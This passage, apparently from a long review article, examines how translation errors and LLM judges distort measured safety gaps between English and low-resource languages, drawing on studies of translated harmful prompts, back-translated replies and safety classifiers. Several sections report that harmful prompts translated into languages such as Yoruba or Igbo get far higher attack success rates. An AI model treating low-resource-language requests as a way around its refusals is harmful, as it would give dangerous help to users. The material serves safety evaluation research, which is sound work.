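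In the first version of the paper, from May 2026, Zhang and colleagues wrote that the mistranslations removed the harmful intent, which made models more likely to comply and so widened the safety gap. The August revision omits this sentence. The explanation works only if complying with a harmless question can count as unsafe, which suggests that the judge compared the reply with the English request. In that case, the widening would be a measurement error, because the models would have done nothing wrong by complying.

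The drink prompts are easier to explain. A model asked how to drink another person's drink may well suggest asking for permission first, which looks like a refusal when compared with either version of the prompt.

Showing the judge the translation prevents this kind of false alarm, but harmless answers to prompts that lost their harmful request then lower the measured rate of harmful answers. Only leaving those prompts out avoids both errors.

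### How a request gets lost

Goyal, Gao and colleagues had reviewers check the translations in *The FLORES-101 Evaluation Benchmark* (2021), a set of sentences for testing machine translation in 101 languages. The reviewers looked for errors in grammar, punctuation, spelling and capitalisation, added or missing information, mistranslation, unnatural phrasing, untranslated text and the wrong level of formality. The first four hardly matter in a safety test, because a request for stolen goods is still harmful when misspelt. The others can change what the model reads, but FLORES-101 is a poor guide to how often this happens with harmful prompts, because its sentences come from news, children's books and travel guides, which rarely contain harmful requests.

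The simplest error is choosing the wrong sense of an ambiguous word. In Bengali, the word chosen for "drugs" means medicine, so the model reads a question about which medicine is the most profitable to sell to children. It is more likely to answer that than a question about drug dealing. A judge that compares the answer with the English prompt will probably lean towards labelling it unsafe, since a list of profitable products looks like compliance, while one that reads the Bengali prompt will probably lean towards safe.

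Slang and idioms are also easy to mistranslate because they don't mean what their individual words suggest. In the Bengali translation, "hot-wire" became "warm", presumably because of the "hot", and "without the alarm going off" became "without turning off the alarm". The translated prompt therefore asks how to warm the car, not how to steal it. A literal translation can also produce nonsense, and a model may respond by asking for clarification. Most judges would count that response as safe or discard it.

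A translation that omits part of a harmful request makes it vaguer. The Bengali drink prompt, for example, still mentions the drink but not the drug. The model is less likely to refuse such a prompt, but its answer also lacks the harmful part, so a judge is more likely to label it safe. The effect on the label depends on how much of the request remains. If the translation omits only a detail and the rest is still harmful, the model may give a truly unsafe reply when it would have refused the complete prompt.

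Sometimes the whole prompt is lost, because translation systems built on language models have safety training and may refuse to translate a harmful request. *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* tested several such systems on 70 Thai items each. With one set of instructions, GPT-4o produced five unusable outputs, some of which looked like refusals. If researchers drop such prompts, the translated test no longer contains the same requests as the English one. The dropped prompts are probably among the most blatant, which the tested model would also tend to refuse. Dropping them would therefore raise the unsafe response rate outside English.

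A translation can also keep the content but soften the tone, for example by making a crude question polite or replacing slang with a clinical term. The model may then treat the request as a factual question and answer it. Unlike in the cases above, the reply can be unsafe and the label correct. The comparison with English is still unfair, because the English prompt was blunter. Zhang and colleagues told their speakers to give overly formal translations of casual prompts a 3 or 4, so many softened prompts would not appear among the 40 worst.

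Translation can also add toxic words that have no equivalent in the original. In *No Language Left Behind* (2022), a project on machine translation for 200 languages, the NLLB Team compiled lists of toxic words in each language to detect this "added toxicity". A prompt that gains a slur or an obscenity looks more hostile, so a model is more likely to refuse it and the response is more likely to be labelled safe. Word lists are less useful for finding requests that have disappeared, because "hot-wire" and "nuke" are not toxic words.

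Text that stays in English has a more predictable effect. The model receives the original request and responds as it does in English, so the measured rate moves towards the English one and the gap shrinks. The reasoning-guided translations contained 274 such cases, 1.2% of the pairs checked. Of these, 179 came from XSTest, where they made up 3.6% of the translations. The effect on a gap at that level is tiny, but the researchers still excluded these pairs from their comparisons between languages. They found the pairs with a program that identifies the language of a text. Their earlier checks had passed them all because they covered only format and completeness.

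### Faithful translations of foreign things

Even an accurate translation can mean less to its readers. Zhang and colleagues' speakers looked at 30 translations they had rated 5 but that had some of the largest safety gaps, and found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. In one Bengali prompt, the user asks for a US politician's Social Security number, an identifier that some countries don't have. In another prompt, the user is hiding from the FBI and wants to reach a country without an extradition agreement with the United States. In 5 of the 12, the speakers felt the prompt had become less threatening or less specific, or had changed in tone, even though the words were right.

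A model may connect such a prompt with the harm less readily in Bengali than in English, and so may answer it. The labels did move towards unsafe in the 12 cases, but the researchers had selected the prompts for that shift. The speakers did not classify perfect translations with ordinary safety gaps, so perhaps 12 in 30 of those also mention something foreign. A foreign reference could also make a prompt harmless, as *The Waste Land* did in Canada.

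There is some evidence that culture is not the main cause of large gaps. In the first version of their paper, Zhang and colleagues pointed out that the average gaps were largest for theft and weapons, which people understand everywhere, and smaller for discrimination, which varies far more between cultures.

*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) compares two versions of the same harmful prompts in Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili. For the first version, the researchers put an English list of harmful questions through Google Translate, and native speakers corrected the results. The speakers then wrote a second version of each prompt, adapted to local culture, with the same harmful intent. The researchers measured the models' internal activations instead of collecting replies. They found the direction in which harmful English prompts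 differ from safe ones, then calculated how much of that difference also appears in the other languages.

Across three models and four languages, adapting the prompts to local culture changed this share by at most 3.2 percentage points. In ten of the twelve model-language combinations, the adapted prompts showed slightly less of the English pattern than the literal ones. If this carries over to refusals, which the study did not test, literal translations of English prompts would make models look slightly safer than they are with the questions local users really ask. The shares were below 10% in eleven of the twelve combinations, even though native speakers had corrected the translations. Small changes in wording seem to matter much less here than the change of language.

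### Automatic quality scores

Few studies have a native speaker for every language, so many rely on automatic quality scores. LaBSE maps sentences from different languages into one vector space, and a translation scores high when it lies close to the original. COMET is trained on human ratings and compares a translation with both the original and a human reference translation. CometKiwi does the same without the reference, an approach called quality estimation. XCOMET also marks the words where it detects an error.

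Zhang and colleagues calculated the correlation between each score's ranking of the translations and the native speakers' ranking. A correlation of 1 means the rankings are identical, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Language | LaBSE | COMET | CometKiwi | XCOMET | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bengali | 0.18 | 0.34 | 0.29 | 0.36 | 0.29 |
| Thai | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| Chinese | −0.02 | 0.12 | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.09 |

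These correlations are weak, and in Chinese the scores were close to useless for ranking. Part of the reason may be that the speakers found no notable fault in 839 of the 945 translations. Most of the ranking therefore depends on whether a speaker preferred a 4 or a 5, which has little to do with whether the request was lost. A more useful measure would be how many of the 40 worst translations a given cut-off would catch.

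Zhang and colleagues are somewhat reassured by the Bengali result, since the scores did at least as well there as in the two languages with more resources. They also note that the four scores agree with each other about as well in Swahili and Javanese as in Bengali. Neither point is very strong. Four of the six mistranslations in the table above are Bengali, and scores match a speaker's judgment more easily when some translations are plainly bad. Agreement between the scores is also weak evidence of accuracy, because three of the four belong to the COMET family and may miss the same errors.

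A low score can still be a good reason to check a translation, but sources with high averages need checking too. In the reasoning-guided project, XSTest had one of the two highest average CometKiwi scores of the six sources scored, 0.86, but also by far the most prompts left in English. Averages are also unreliable for comparing languages. Bengali had the highest average in that project and Arabic the lowest, but the researchers warn that the scores are not calibrated between languages and use them only to rank translations within a single language.

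Round-trip translation is another common check. A second program translates the prompt back into English, and researchers compare the result with the original. This would catch "warm a car". It would miss an idiom translated word for word if the second program also translated word for word, because the idiom would come back intact even though no Bengali reader would have understood it. English text that was never translated would probably also come back nearly unchanged and score very well. The second program can also damage a good translation. The reasoning-guided project's round-trip versions were close in meaning to the originals, with LaBSE similarities of 0.92 to 0.95, and its researchers think these figures underestimate the quality of the translations because of such damage.

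### Ways to keep the request intact

One solution is to avoid the languages that are hardest to translate into. *LLMs Lost in Translation* (Friedrich, Tedeschi et al., 2024) introduced M-ALERT, which has 75,000 prompts but covers only five European languages, all of them high-resource. Machine translation works best in such languages, so fewer prompts should lose their request. However, M-ALERT cannot measure the safety gap between high- and low-resource languages because it includes no low-resource ones.

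LinguaSafe (Ning, Gu and colleagues, 2025) covers twelve languages with three kinds of prompt. Some are translations, which go through automatic quality estimation and human refinement. Others are "transcreations", which people rewrite for a new audience, and native speakers wrote the rest from scratch. These native prompts can't lose their request in translation, but Zhang and colleagues note that they make up only a fraction of the dataset. They also have no matched counterparts in other languages, so a model that does worse on the native Malay prompts than on the English ones may simply have faced harder prompts.

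*RTP-LX* (2024) uses transcreation throughout. People rewrote its toxic prompts in 28 languages, and one part of the dataset targets language that is toxic only in a particular culture. Transcreated prompts are closer to what a native speaker might write, but they no longer match exactly across languages. They are therefore better suited to testing how a model behaves in one language than to measuring the difference between two.

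*Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation* keeps the items matched across languages and tries to automate the care a human translator would take. A strong reasoning model, GPT-5.4 Thinking, wrote three sets of translation instructions. One emphasised format, one the meaning and intent of the test, and one fluent language. The researchers tried each set with five translation models on 70 Thai items and chose GPT-5-mini with the instructions about meaning, which returned 68 usable translations. GPT-5.1 returned all 70, but translating the whole collection with it would have cost about $145 instead of $97. The trial mainly measured whether output was complete and correctly formatted, and it covered only Thai, so it doesn't show that the chosen combination preserves requests better than the others.

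The system then translated seven English test sets into eleven languages. In the two sets for which the researchers kept repair records, 978 of 6,820 translations (about one in seven) failed the format checks. GPT-4o retranslated the failed items from the English originals, since patching a faulty translation might have preserved its omissions. After several rounds, only four were still missing, and the researchers recorded them as such. Discarding every translation that failed at the first attempt would have removed about a seventh of the prompts in these two sets, and the removed prompts would not have been a random sample.

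The project also tested directly whether harmful requests had become harmless in translation. Another model, Gemma 3 12B, labelled 1,213 English prompts and their translations as harmful or benign, seeing one version at a time. Of the prompts it labelled harmful in English, it labelled 6.7% benign in translation. The figure ranged from 5.2% in Russian to 8.6% in Persian, with Bengali at 8.5%.

Some of the 6.7% must come from Gemma's own inconsistency as a judge. Gemma agreed with the original dataset labels on only 88.7% of the English prompts, where no translation was involved, and on 85.2% to 88.4% of the translations. Its English and translated labels matched 99.2% of the time for StrongREJECT, whose prompts are plainly harmful, but only about 90% of the time for two test sets that deliberately contain borderline cases. So translation seems to have removed the harmful request from very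 few plainly harmful prompts, and most of the 6.7% probably comes from prompts that Gemma found hard to classify in any language. Running the same test on reworded English prompts would show how much Gemma's labels change without translation.

When Gemma was shown the English and the translation side by side, it judged that 99.6% of the translations preserved the intent or the mathematical content, and that only 0.3% of the safety and conversation items had become softer. The first test gave much more cause for concern, with about one harmful prompt in fifteen in doubt, though the two tests do not measure quite the same thing. The researchers use both results to find translations to check, and say that they do not yet have verified human ratings.

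Checking 1,213 safety prompts in eleven languages would require native speakers to read more than 13,000 pairs of originals and translations, but they can estimate translation fidelity from a random sample. If about 95% of the translations keep their request, a sample of 200 per language estimates that percentage to within about three points. Zhang and colleagues' three volunteers each rated more than 200.

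## Replies translated back into English before grading

Many researchers translate models' replies into English before grading them. An error in this translation can change a reply's label even when the prompt was translated accurately and the judge grades English text correctly. Native speakers can check a few hundred translated prompts before a test begins, but replies are harder to check because every model produces new ones in every language.

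### Why researchers translate the replies

Researchers translate replies into English before grading mainly because judges work best in English. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) translated non-English replies before grading them with WildGuard, an open classifier that detects refusals and harmful text, because WildGuard is less reliable in other languages. Translation also lets researchers read the replies and notice when a label looks wrong. *S-Eval* (2024), which translated GPT-4 replies from Bengali and Swahili, gave a more general reason, citing English's "status as a universal language".

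The drawback is that English replies skip this step, so any mistake the translator adds is a differential error.

### How labels change after translation

Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026) made the most direct measurement in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*. They gave ten models harmful requests together with a web page the models could open. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and a score of 3 or more counted as harmful. They then translated samples of answers in four languages into English with NLLB-200, the open model from the No Language Left Behind project, and had GPT-4o score them again, changing nothing else.

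One experiment used requests in the test language, and the other used English requests that the model had to answer in the test language.

| Answers | Number | Harmful before translation | Harmful after | Safe to harmful | Harmful to safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Igbo, Igbo request | 163 | 46.6% | 57.1% | 31 | 14 |
| Swahili, Swahili request | 148 | 51.4% | 58.8% | 18 | 7 |
| Lao, Lao request | 75 | 49.3% | 58.7% | 10 | 3 |
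| Haitian Creole, Creole request | 76 | 48.7% | 51.3% | 3 | 1 |
| Igbo, English request | 169 | 47.9% | 57.4% | 20 | 4 |
| Swahili, English request | 171 | 49.7% | 49.1% | 8 | 9 |

Harmful labels became more common in five of the six samples. The increase was statistically significant in both Igbo samples and in the Swahili sample with Swahili requests.

About half the answers in each sample were labelled harmful before translation, so the overall harmful rates don't show how much translation could distort a more typical study with fewer harmful replies. In the first Igbo sample, 31 of the 87 answers that GPT-4o had labelled safe (36%) were labelled harmful after translation, and 14 of the 76 it had labelled harmful (18%) were labelled safe. If the same shares changed in a study where 10% of replies were labelled harmful before translation, about 40% would be labelled harmful afterwards.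 The real effect would probably be smaller, because many of the safe answers in this experiment were failed attempts to help, especially from the smaller models, and translation should change the label of a plain refusal less often than that of a muddled answer.

These figures show which way the labels changed, but not which labels were right. No native speaker graded the answers in these four languages, so GPT-4o may have missed some harmful content in Igbo and found it in the English translation. There is some evidence against this. Nawal and colleagues had a second judge, Gemini 3.1 Pro, read answers in the original languages, and it labelled fewer of them harmful than GPT-4o did in all four. If Gemini was right, GPT-4o was already labelling too many harmless answers as harmful, and translation added more of these errors. Preliminary experiments for *Do Methods to Jailbreak and Defend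 LLMs Generalize Across Languages?* favoured grading without translation, which also suggests that at least some of the changes are errors.

The choice of translator matters too. Nawal and colleagues retranslated some of the answers with Microsoft's Azure service. For answers to Igbo requests, the labels on the two English versions agreed only 72.6% of the time, when guessing would give about 50%. GPT-4o gave the same label to the original and both translations in 60.3% of cases. Nawal and colleagues regard the agreement between translators as support for the labels, which is reasonable for the Swahili answers to English requests (85.5%) but hard to accept for Igbo. *PolyGuard* (2025), a paper on a safety classifier for 17 languages, used GPT-4o to rate translated prompts and replies. NLLB produced more poor translations than TowerInstruct, a language model built for translation, in the languages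 that TowerInstruct supports.

In *When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?*, Samway, Takagi and colleagues (2026) found a similar shift in Zulu. They asked models about government actions that restrict people's rights, and a judge rated how strongly each reply endorsed the action. The judge rated original and translated replies similarly for Spanish, Chinese and other well-resourced languages. For Zulu, the translated replies seemed to endorse the restrictions more than the originals did, and more of the ratings were at the extremes. Endorsing such a restriction differs from giving an unsafe reply, but a judge could misread either kind of reply in the same way if translation removed a qualification.

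Translations from high-resource languages can also contain errors. *Beg to Differ* (2025), a study of model reasoning, had a native speaker check 30 Spanish texts translated into English, and the speaker marked 2 for errors. Because the sample is so small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 22%, and an error in a reasoning text might not change a safety label.

### What can change in a reply

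Nobody sorted the changed labels in these experiments by cause, so most of the explanations below are plausible rather than measured.

Translation systems learn to write fluent English, which can make a poor reply look more coherent than it was. Suppose a model answers the Swahili sandwich question with a jumble of phrases about a fridge, a colleague and lunchtime that would be useless to a Swahili speaker. The translation may join these phrases into advice to open the fridge while the colleague is at lunch, and the judge then labels the reply unsafe.

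The scores from Nawal and colleagues fit this explanation. In the Igbo and Swahili samples, labels before and after translation agreed on 72.4% to 90.1% of answers. When only scores of 4 or 5 counted as harmful, agreement rose to between 89.9% and 94.6%. An answer that scores 3 engages with the request and offers related content without precautions, whereas a score of 4 requires prohibited content. Many of the label changes therefore involved answers near the border between caution and vague cooperation. Agreement also rose partly because fewer answers score 4 or more, so fewer labels can change.

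Translation can drop the "not" from a refusal or make the refusal vaguer. For example, "I won't help you take someone's lunch" may become a general remark about shared fridges, which a judge is more likely to wrongly label unsafe. But a good translation can prevent the same error, because a judge trained mainly on English may not recognise a polite refusal in Swahili.

Losing a specific detail in translation usually makes a reply look safer than it is. If the reply names the shelf and the time when the kitchen is empty, but the translation says only that timing matters, the judge may label usable instructions safe. How often this happens depends on the grading scale. A judge that counts any related content as harmful would label both versions unsafe, while one that looks for usable instructions would label only the original unsafe.

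Translation systems sometimes invent sentences, particularly when the original is broken or repetitive. *S-Eval* found that one model often gave irrelevant and repeated replies in Korean, which might trigger such inventions. Invented advice would cause a safe reply to be labelled unsafe, and an invented apology would cause an unsafe reply to be labelled safe. It is hard to predict which error is more common.

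Some replies mix languages, such as Swahili followed by English. A translator that expects only Swahili may drop or garble the English part, which can lead a grader to label a reply safe because harmful instructions were lost, or unsafe because a refusal was lost. The figures for Igbo and the other three languages probably leave out most of these errors, because Nawal and colleagues kept only answers that a language-detection program assigned to the test language. In *Scaling Multilingual Safety and Reasoning Evaluation through Reasoning-Guided Translation*, the two tested models answered in the language of the prompt at least 94.6% of the time, though none of the paper's eleven languages is as poorly resourced as Igbo.

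Length can also be a problem. NLLB-200 works on short passages, so Nawal and colleagues cut answers into pieces of at most 384 tokens (words or parts of words) and translated each piece separately. Splitting an answer can separate a pronoun or a warning from the instructions it belongs to, which could change the label in either direction.

A translator built on a chat model may refuse to translate replies as well as prompts. *Translate, then Detect* (Bell, Sánchez et al., 2025) measured such refusals on toxic social media posts and comments. Llama 3.1 8B declined to translate some of them, most often in Thai. If it declined to translate a harmful reply, the judge would receive the refusal instead and would probably label it safe. Further training on translation data lowered the refusal rate in every language tested, and the retrained model translated every text in a sample checked by hand.

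### The set-up of Minionese

Ifebi and colleagues used Google Translate to put 385 harmful prompts from AdvBench into 17 languages. They grouped these languages and English into four tiers. The lowest tier contains Yoruba, Zulu, Scottish Gaelic, Guaraní and Javanese. Three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered the prompts, and NLLB-200 translated the non-English replies into English. WildGuard was the only main judge, and any reply it did not classify as a refusal counted as a successful attack.

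For Llama 3.1 8B, the average success rate was about 8% in the top tier and close to 80% in the lowest, with 100% in Yoruba. The researchers warn that NLLB-200 gets worse in very-low-resource languages and may bias the results for the lowest tier. They don't say in which direction, but an overestimate is more likely because they count any reply that isn't a refusal as a success. A refusal that is unrecognizable after translation therefore counts as a success, and a harmful reply still counts as one if it loses its details. Translation would lower the rate only if it made some other reply look like a refusal.

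Back-translation alone is unlikely to explain the highest figures. If Llama's true rate in Yoruba were 8%, as in the top tier, and labels changed as often as in the first Igbo sample, the worst of the six, the measured rate would be about 39%. This comparison is rough because the judge and the counting rule were different. Back-translation is a more plausible explanation for Aya Expanse 8B's average of about 35% in the lowest tier.

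Before translating, the researchers discarded replies that were very short, contained invalid characters or were in neither the test language nor English. Almost every reply passed, which they take as evidence that the high rates reflect real safety failures. But the filter doesn't check meaning, so a long, irrelevant paragraph in Yoruba would pass and then count as a success unless WildGuard classified its translation as a refusal.

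They also compared WildGuard's labels with human judgments on a random sample and found complete agreement, but they do not report the sample's size or languages. If the human judges read only the English translations, this agreement cannot reveal translation errors, which is the same weakness as in Deng and colleagues' pilot.

### A reassuring check in better-resourced languages

Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026), in *Who Pays More for Safety?*, ran a much fuller set of checks and found that back-translation had little effect. However, they mainly measured lost helpfulness. They compared four open models with versions edited to remove the tendency to refuse, using harmless prompts that sound dangerous. GPT-5-mini chose the more helpful reply from each pair, and the "safety cost" is how often it chose the edited version's reply. For most of the models, this rate was higher in other languages than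 in English.

To test whether the language of grading mattered, the researchers translated the Chinese, Korean and Thai replies from three of the models into English with Google's service and had GPT-5-mini compare the 2,700 pairs again. The measure, which runs from 0 to 1, changed by at most 0.07 in each combination of model, language and test set. The average change was below 0.02 in every language and below 0.01 overall.

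The correlation between the original and new results for individual pairs was about 0.78, so a fair number of verdicts must have changed. Those changes mostly cancelled out in the averages, except in the Igbo samples, where far more labels changed from safe to harmful than the other way.

Translation errors are also more likely to cancel out in this design because the same system translated both replies in a pair. If it made both slightly vaguer, the better one could still win. Errors can't cancel this way when a judge labels a single reply safe or unsafe, because there is no second reply to compare it with. Yoon and colleagues also measured unsafe response rates on MultiJail, but the regrading covered only the helpfulness comparisons.

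Their other checks mostly concern the prompts and the judge:

- **Prompt translations.** Average CometKiwi scores for six languages were within about 0.06 of each other, from 0.77 in Chinese to 0.83 in Korean. Native speakers rated 50 prompts each in Korean and Chinese, and the average for preserving the meaning was about 4.8 out of 5 in both.
- **Human agreement.** One native speaker each of English, Korean and Chinese compared about 100 pairs of replies in the original language. Cohen's kappa with the judge was 0.66, 0.63 and 0.65. When both chose a winner, they chose the same one 93%, 88% and 90% of the time.
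- **A second judge.** GPT-5.2 regraded 1,800 pairs. Its average results were within 0.025 of GPT-5-mini's in each language, and the order of the languages stayed the same.
- **Reply length.** Comparing only replies of similar length reduced the extra cost outside English by about 30% in the two models where it was clearest, but did not remove it.

The researchers also tested whether editing the models had caused the difference. On ordinary harmless prompts, the extra penalty outside English fell from 19.3 to 6.2 points for Gemma 3 and from 10.9 to about zero for Qwen2.5, so most of it seems tied to prompts that sound dangerous. General ability fell by similar amounts across languages. They also trained two versions of a smaller Qwen3 model, one with safety data and one without, and the penalty was again highest in English, as in the edited Qwen3.

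These checks support using back-translation to compare helpfulness in Chinese, Korean and Thai. They provide little evidence about low-resource languages such as Igbo or Yoruba, because the lowest-resource languages in the study are Thai and Ukrainian, both medium-resource, and the regrading did not include Ukrainian.

### What toxicity detection adds

Bell and colleagues asked whether it is better to detect toxic text directly or translate it into English first. They had human labels for texts in 17 languages, so they could measure which method was more accurate, which was not possible in the Igbo experiment. Their measure was the AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a random toxic text higher than a random harmless one. A perfect classifier has an AUC of 1, and random guessing has an AUC of 0.5.

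The best combination of translator and English classifier beat the best classifier working in the original language in 13 of 16 languages. In Ukrainian, for example, the AUC was 0.85 with translation and 0.64 without. This comparison favored translation because the researchers could choose from more combinations, but translation still did better in 12 of 16 languages when they used the same multilingual classifier for both methods. However, the classifiers working in the original language had been trained on a different kind of text from the test. Translation did better in only three of seven languages when compared with classifiers trained on the same kind of text as the test, in the same language.

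Translation helped more when a language had more web text and when the translation was better. Both effects were stronger for NLLB than for the translators built on language models. Bell and colleagues therefore warn that translating first could widen the accuracy gap between high- and low-resource languages.

Four of the 13 wins for translation mean very little, because in Kannada, Malayalam, Tamil and Telugu it raised the AUC only to between 0.44 and 0.49, which is still worse than guessing. The texts in these languages and in Hindi, which also scored below 0.5, all came from one dataset, whose labels may not match what the classifiers detect. Amharic had the least web text of the 17 languages but the highest AUC with translation, 0.99, so a language's resource level alone doesn't determine how well the classifiers work on translated text.

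Llama 3.1 8B, also used as a judge, labelled translated text more accurately than the original in six of the seven low-resource languages (those with the least web text), and an English classifier did better still in six of the seven. A small model that reads Kannada badly has more to gain from an English version, which could explain why this result seems to contradict the finding that translation helps most in high-resource languages. The result is also less certain than it looks, because even the best classifiers scored below chance in all seven languages except Amharic.

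A toxicity detector looks for insults and slurs, which polite instructions for theft don't contain. The study is therefore better evidence of how translation affects classifiers in general than of how many unsafe replies a safety judge would catch.

### When to translate

Back-translation helps when the translator handles the language much better than the judge does, as is probably the case when an English classifier such as WildGuard grades replies in Spanish or Ukrainian. It is more likely to make grading worse when the judge already handles the original language reasonably well, when the replies are vague, or when the translator was trained on little text in the language. Judges and translators are both trained on existing text, so translation is often least accurate in the languages where judges most need it.

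Researchers can find out which case applies by grading a sample both in the original language and in English translation, then asking a native speaker to settle the disagreements. In the first Igbo sample, the speaker would have had to read 45 of the 163 answers. The speaker would also need to check some answers whose labels agreed, because GPT-4o can make the same mistake in both languages.

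## How judges misclassify replies in low-resource languages

Some studies skip back-translation and have the judge read each reply in its original language. This avoids back-translation errors, but the judge must then understand Igbo or Swahili. The judge can also make mistakes that have little to do with language, such as treating an apology as a refusal. Those mistakes can create a gap between languages only if the judge makes them more often in one language than in another.

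### Poor comprehension

A judge may not understand the reply well enough to classify it. *UbuntuGuard* (Abdullahi, Mgonzo and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 judges in ten African languages, including Swahili, Igbo and Yoruba. Each judge was given a policy with five to eight rules and a conversation, and had to decide whether the chatbot in the conversation had broken any of the rules. Models wrote the policies and conversations in English, starting from questions by African doctors, teachers, lawyers and other professionals, and Google Translate then translated them.

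The table gives F1 scores for seven of the judges. F1 combines the share of violations a judge catches with the share of its flags that are correct, and a perfect score is 100.

| Judge | All in English | African-language conversation, English policy | All in the African language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.5 | 87.6 | 76.5 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 20B | 97.3 | 84.9 | 78.3 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard 120B | 95.1 | 81.5 | 52.0 |
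| CultureGuard 8B | 86.8 | 69.9 | 67.0 |
| Qwen3Guard 8B | 63.7 | 30.3 | 41.8 |
| PolyGuard 7B | 58.3 | 60.5 | 60.9 |
| NeMoGuard 8B | 36.9 | 1.8 | 1.4 |

Fourteen of the 15 judges did worse when only the language of the conversation changed. The exception, PolyGuard, already had a low score in English. Some of the drop may come from the translations, because a conversation that broke a rule in English may no longer break it in Igbo. The researchers discarded items with low automatic quality scores, but native speakers helped set the cut-off in only four languages, using 20 items per language.

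F1 doesn't show whether a judge misses violations, which lowers the measured unsafe response rate, or raises false alarms, which increases it. NeMoGuard's score of 1.8 suggests that it caught almost no violations, but the other scores could reflect either kind of error. *BabelSafe* (2026), another multilingual benchmark, also reports each classifier's sensitivity and false alarm rate, which are needed to correct a measured rate.

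Judges seem to handle simple replies better. In *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o mini answer 56 requests about violence and other obvious harms. Most of the answers were refusals or standard disclaimers. The researchers used Google Translate to translate the requests and answers into French, Arabic, Farsi, Hindi and Telugu, and had six judges answer yes-or-no questions about each one. They measured agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but works with any number of raters.

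The judges agreed on whether a reply was a refusal as well in Telugu (0.92) as in English (0.90). Their agreement on whether a reply was safe fell from 0.60 in English to 0.48 in Hindi and 0.42 in Telugu. The judges could evidently recognise a refusal in Telugu, so poor comprehension is unlikely to be the whole explanation for the lower agreement on safety. But a translated stock refusal may be easier to recognise than one a model writes directly in Telugu.

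Fu and Liu tested judges on tasks unrelated to safety, such as checking answers to reading and maths questions. Every answer was correct, so a perfect judge would have accepted all of them in every language. Llama 3.3 70B accepted 79% of the answers to reading questions. On the maths questions, its verdicts in Telugu agreed with its verdicts on the same answers in English barely more often than chance would predict (kappa 0.002). Larger models were not reliably more consistent, and neither was Aya Expanse, a model trained for multilingual use. All five judges date from 2024 or earlier, so current models may do better. Because the test included no wrong answers, it could detect only rejections of correct ones, the equivalent of false alarms in safety judging.

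### Safety classifiers

Vishnubhotla and colleagues also tested Llama Guard 4, a trained safety classifier, on 300 requests for advice or decisions in areas such as lending, hiring and visas. It labelled 64% of the requests safe in English and 71% in French, but only 30% in Hindi and 32% in Telugu. At least a third of the requests therefore got a different label in Hindi than in English, although they were translations of the same text.

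These were requests rather than replies, and many were borderline, so the effect on ordinary replies may be smaller. A classifier that treated replies the same way would make a model look much less safe in Hindi than in English. Classifiers can also miss more harmful text in a low-resource language. Llama 3.3 70B labelled 4 of the 56 requests about obvious harms safe in English, but 11 in Telugu.

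Judges probably misclassify replies in low-resource languages partly because developers have little safety data in those languages. *CREST* (2025), a classifier for 100 languages, was trained on data translated into only 13 high-resource ones and relies on similarities between languages to cover the rest. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026), which introduces another classifier, argues that a model can understand a language and still classify text in it badly if it was never trained to distinguish safe from unsafe text in that language.

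### Apologies and warnings

Models often apologise when they refuse, so a judge may learn to treat an apology as a sign of safety. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, tested this by adding a standard apology to the start of a reply and leaving the rest unchanged. They asked eleven judges which version was safer, and the correct answer was always a tie.

GPT-4 Turbo preferred the version with the apology by a net 97 points out of 100, and GPT-4o preferred it by 83. Command R preferred the version without the apology by 49 points, while Command R Plus almost always rated the two versions as tied. In a more realistic test, where the judges compared replies from two different models, adding an apology to all of one model's replies raised its share of wins by up to 15 points.

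The experiment did not compare languages, so its effect on the gap between high- and low-resource languages is uncertain. But a judge that recognises apologies mainly in English might pass an English reply that apologises and then explains how to steal the sandwich. It might also flag a Swahili refusal because it doesn't recognise the opening apology. The first error lowers the measured rate of unsafe replies in English and the second raises the rate in Swahili, so both widen the measured gap.

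Judges can also overlook a missing warning. In one of Vishnubhotla and colleagues' examples, GPT-4o mini predicted a woman's credit score in a single sentence. Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the English version safe because it contained nothing harmful, but the Hindi version unsafe because it had no explanation or disclaimer. A human reader agreed with the Hindi label, so the judge's mistake was in English. In the English and Hindi replies the researchers read, this judge was generally better at detecting what a reply contained than what it left out.

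Changing the wording of a reply can affect the label as much as changing its language. The researchers also produced ten English paraphrases of each advice reply, varying the tone, length and order but keeping the facts. Gemini's safety labels matched in 78% of comparisons between paraphrases, and in 87% of comparisons between languages. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the figures were 85% and 80%. If a model is more hesitant or more formal in Swahili than in English, the judge may be reacting to the style of the reply rather than its language.

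### English rubrics and cut-offs

Zhang and colleagues gave the judge an English rubric, or list of criteria, for all ten languages. On their scale, a refusal that gives only general information scores 4 and counts as safe, while one that includes some useful details scores 3 and counts as unsafe.

Suppose a model declines in Swahili to help steal a sandwich, but mentions that the kitchen is usually empty at three o'clock. A judge with a poor grasp of Swahili will find it harder to tell whether that is a general remark or a useful detail. A one-point difference in its score can then move the reply across the cut-off between safe and unsafe. Most replies in the study scored 1 or 5, well away from the cut-off, which limits the effect of these errors. A test with more half-refusals would be more affected.

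Translating the rubric doesn't necessarily help. In *UbuntuGuard*, 11 of the 15 judges did worse when the conversation and the policy were both in the African language than when the policy stayed in English. The translated policies were often poor, which may explain part of the drop. In Igbo, they averaged 43% for quality, compared with 92% for the conversations, although the researchers removed the worst policies before testing the judges. A rubric written by a native speaker might do better, but the study did not test one.

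More detailed rubrics don't reliably help either. When Fu and Liu gave GPT-4o detailed rules for each grade and asked it to explain its verdicts, its consistency between languages on reading questions fell from 0.32 to 0.22. Asking for an explanation improved consistency in all four of their comparisons, though sometimes only slightly. Zhang and colleagues asked the judge to explain its labels in one short sentence and told it to spend little time thinking, which may have made the labels somewhat less consistent.

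### Three judges on the same replies

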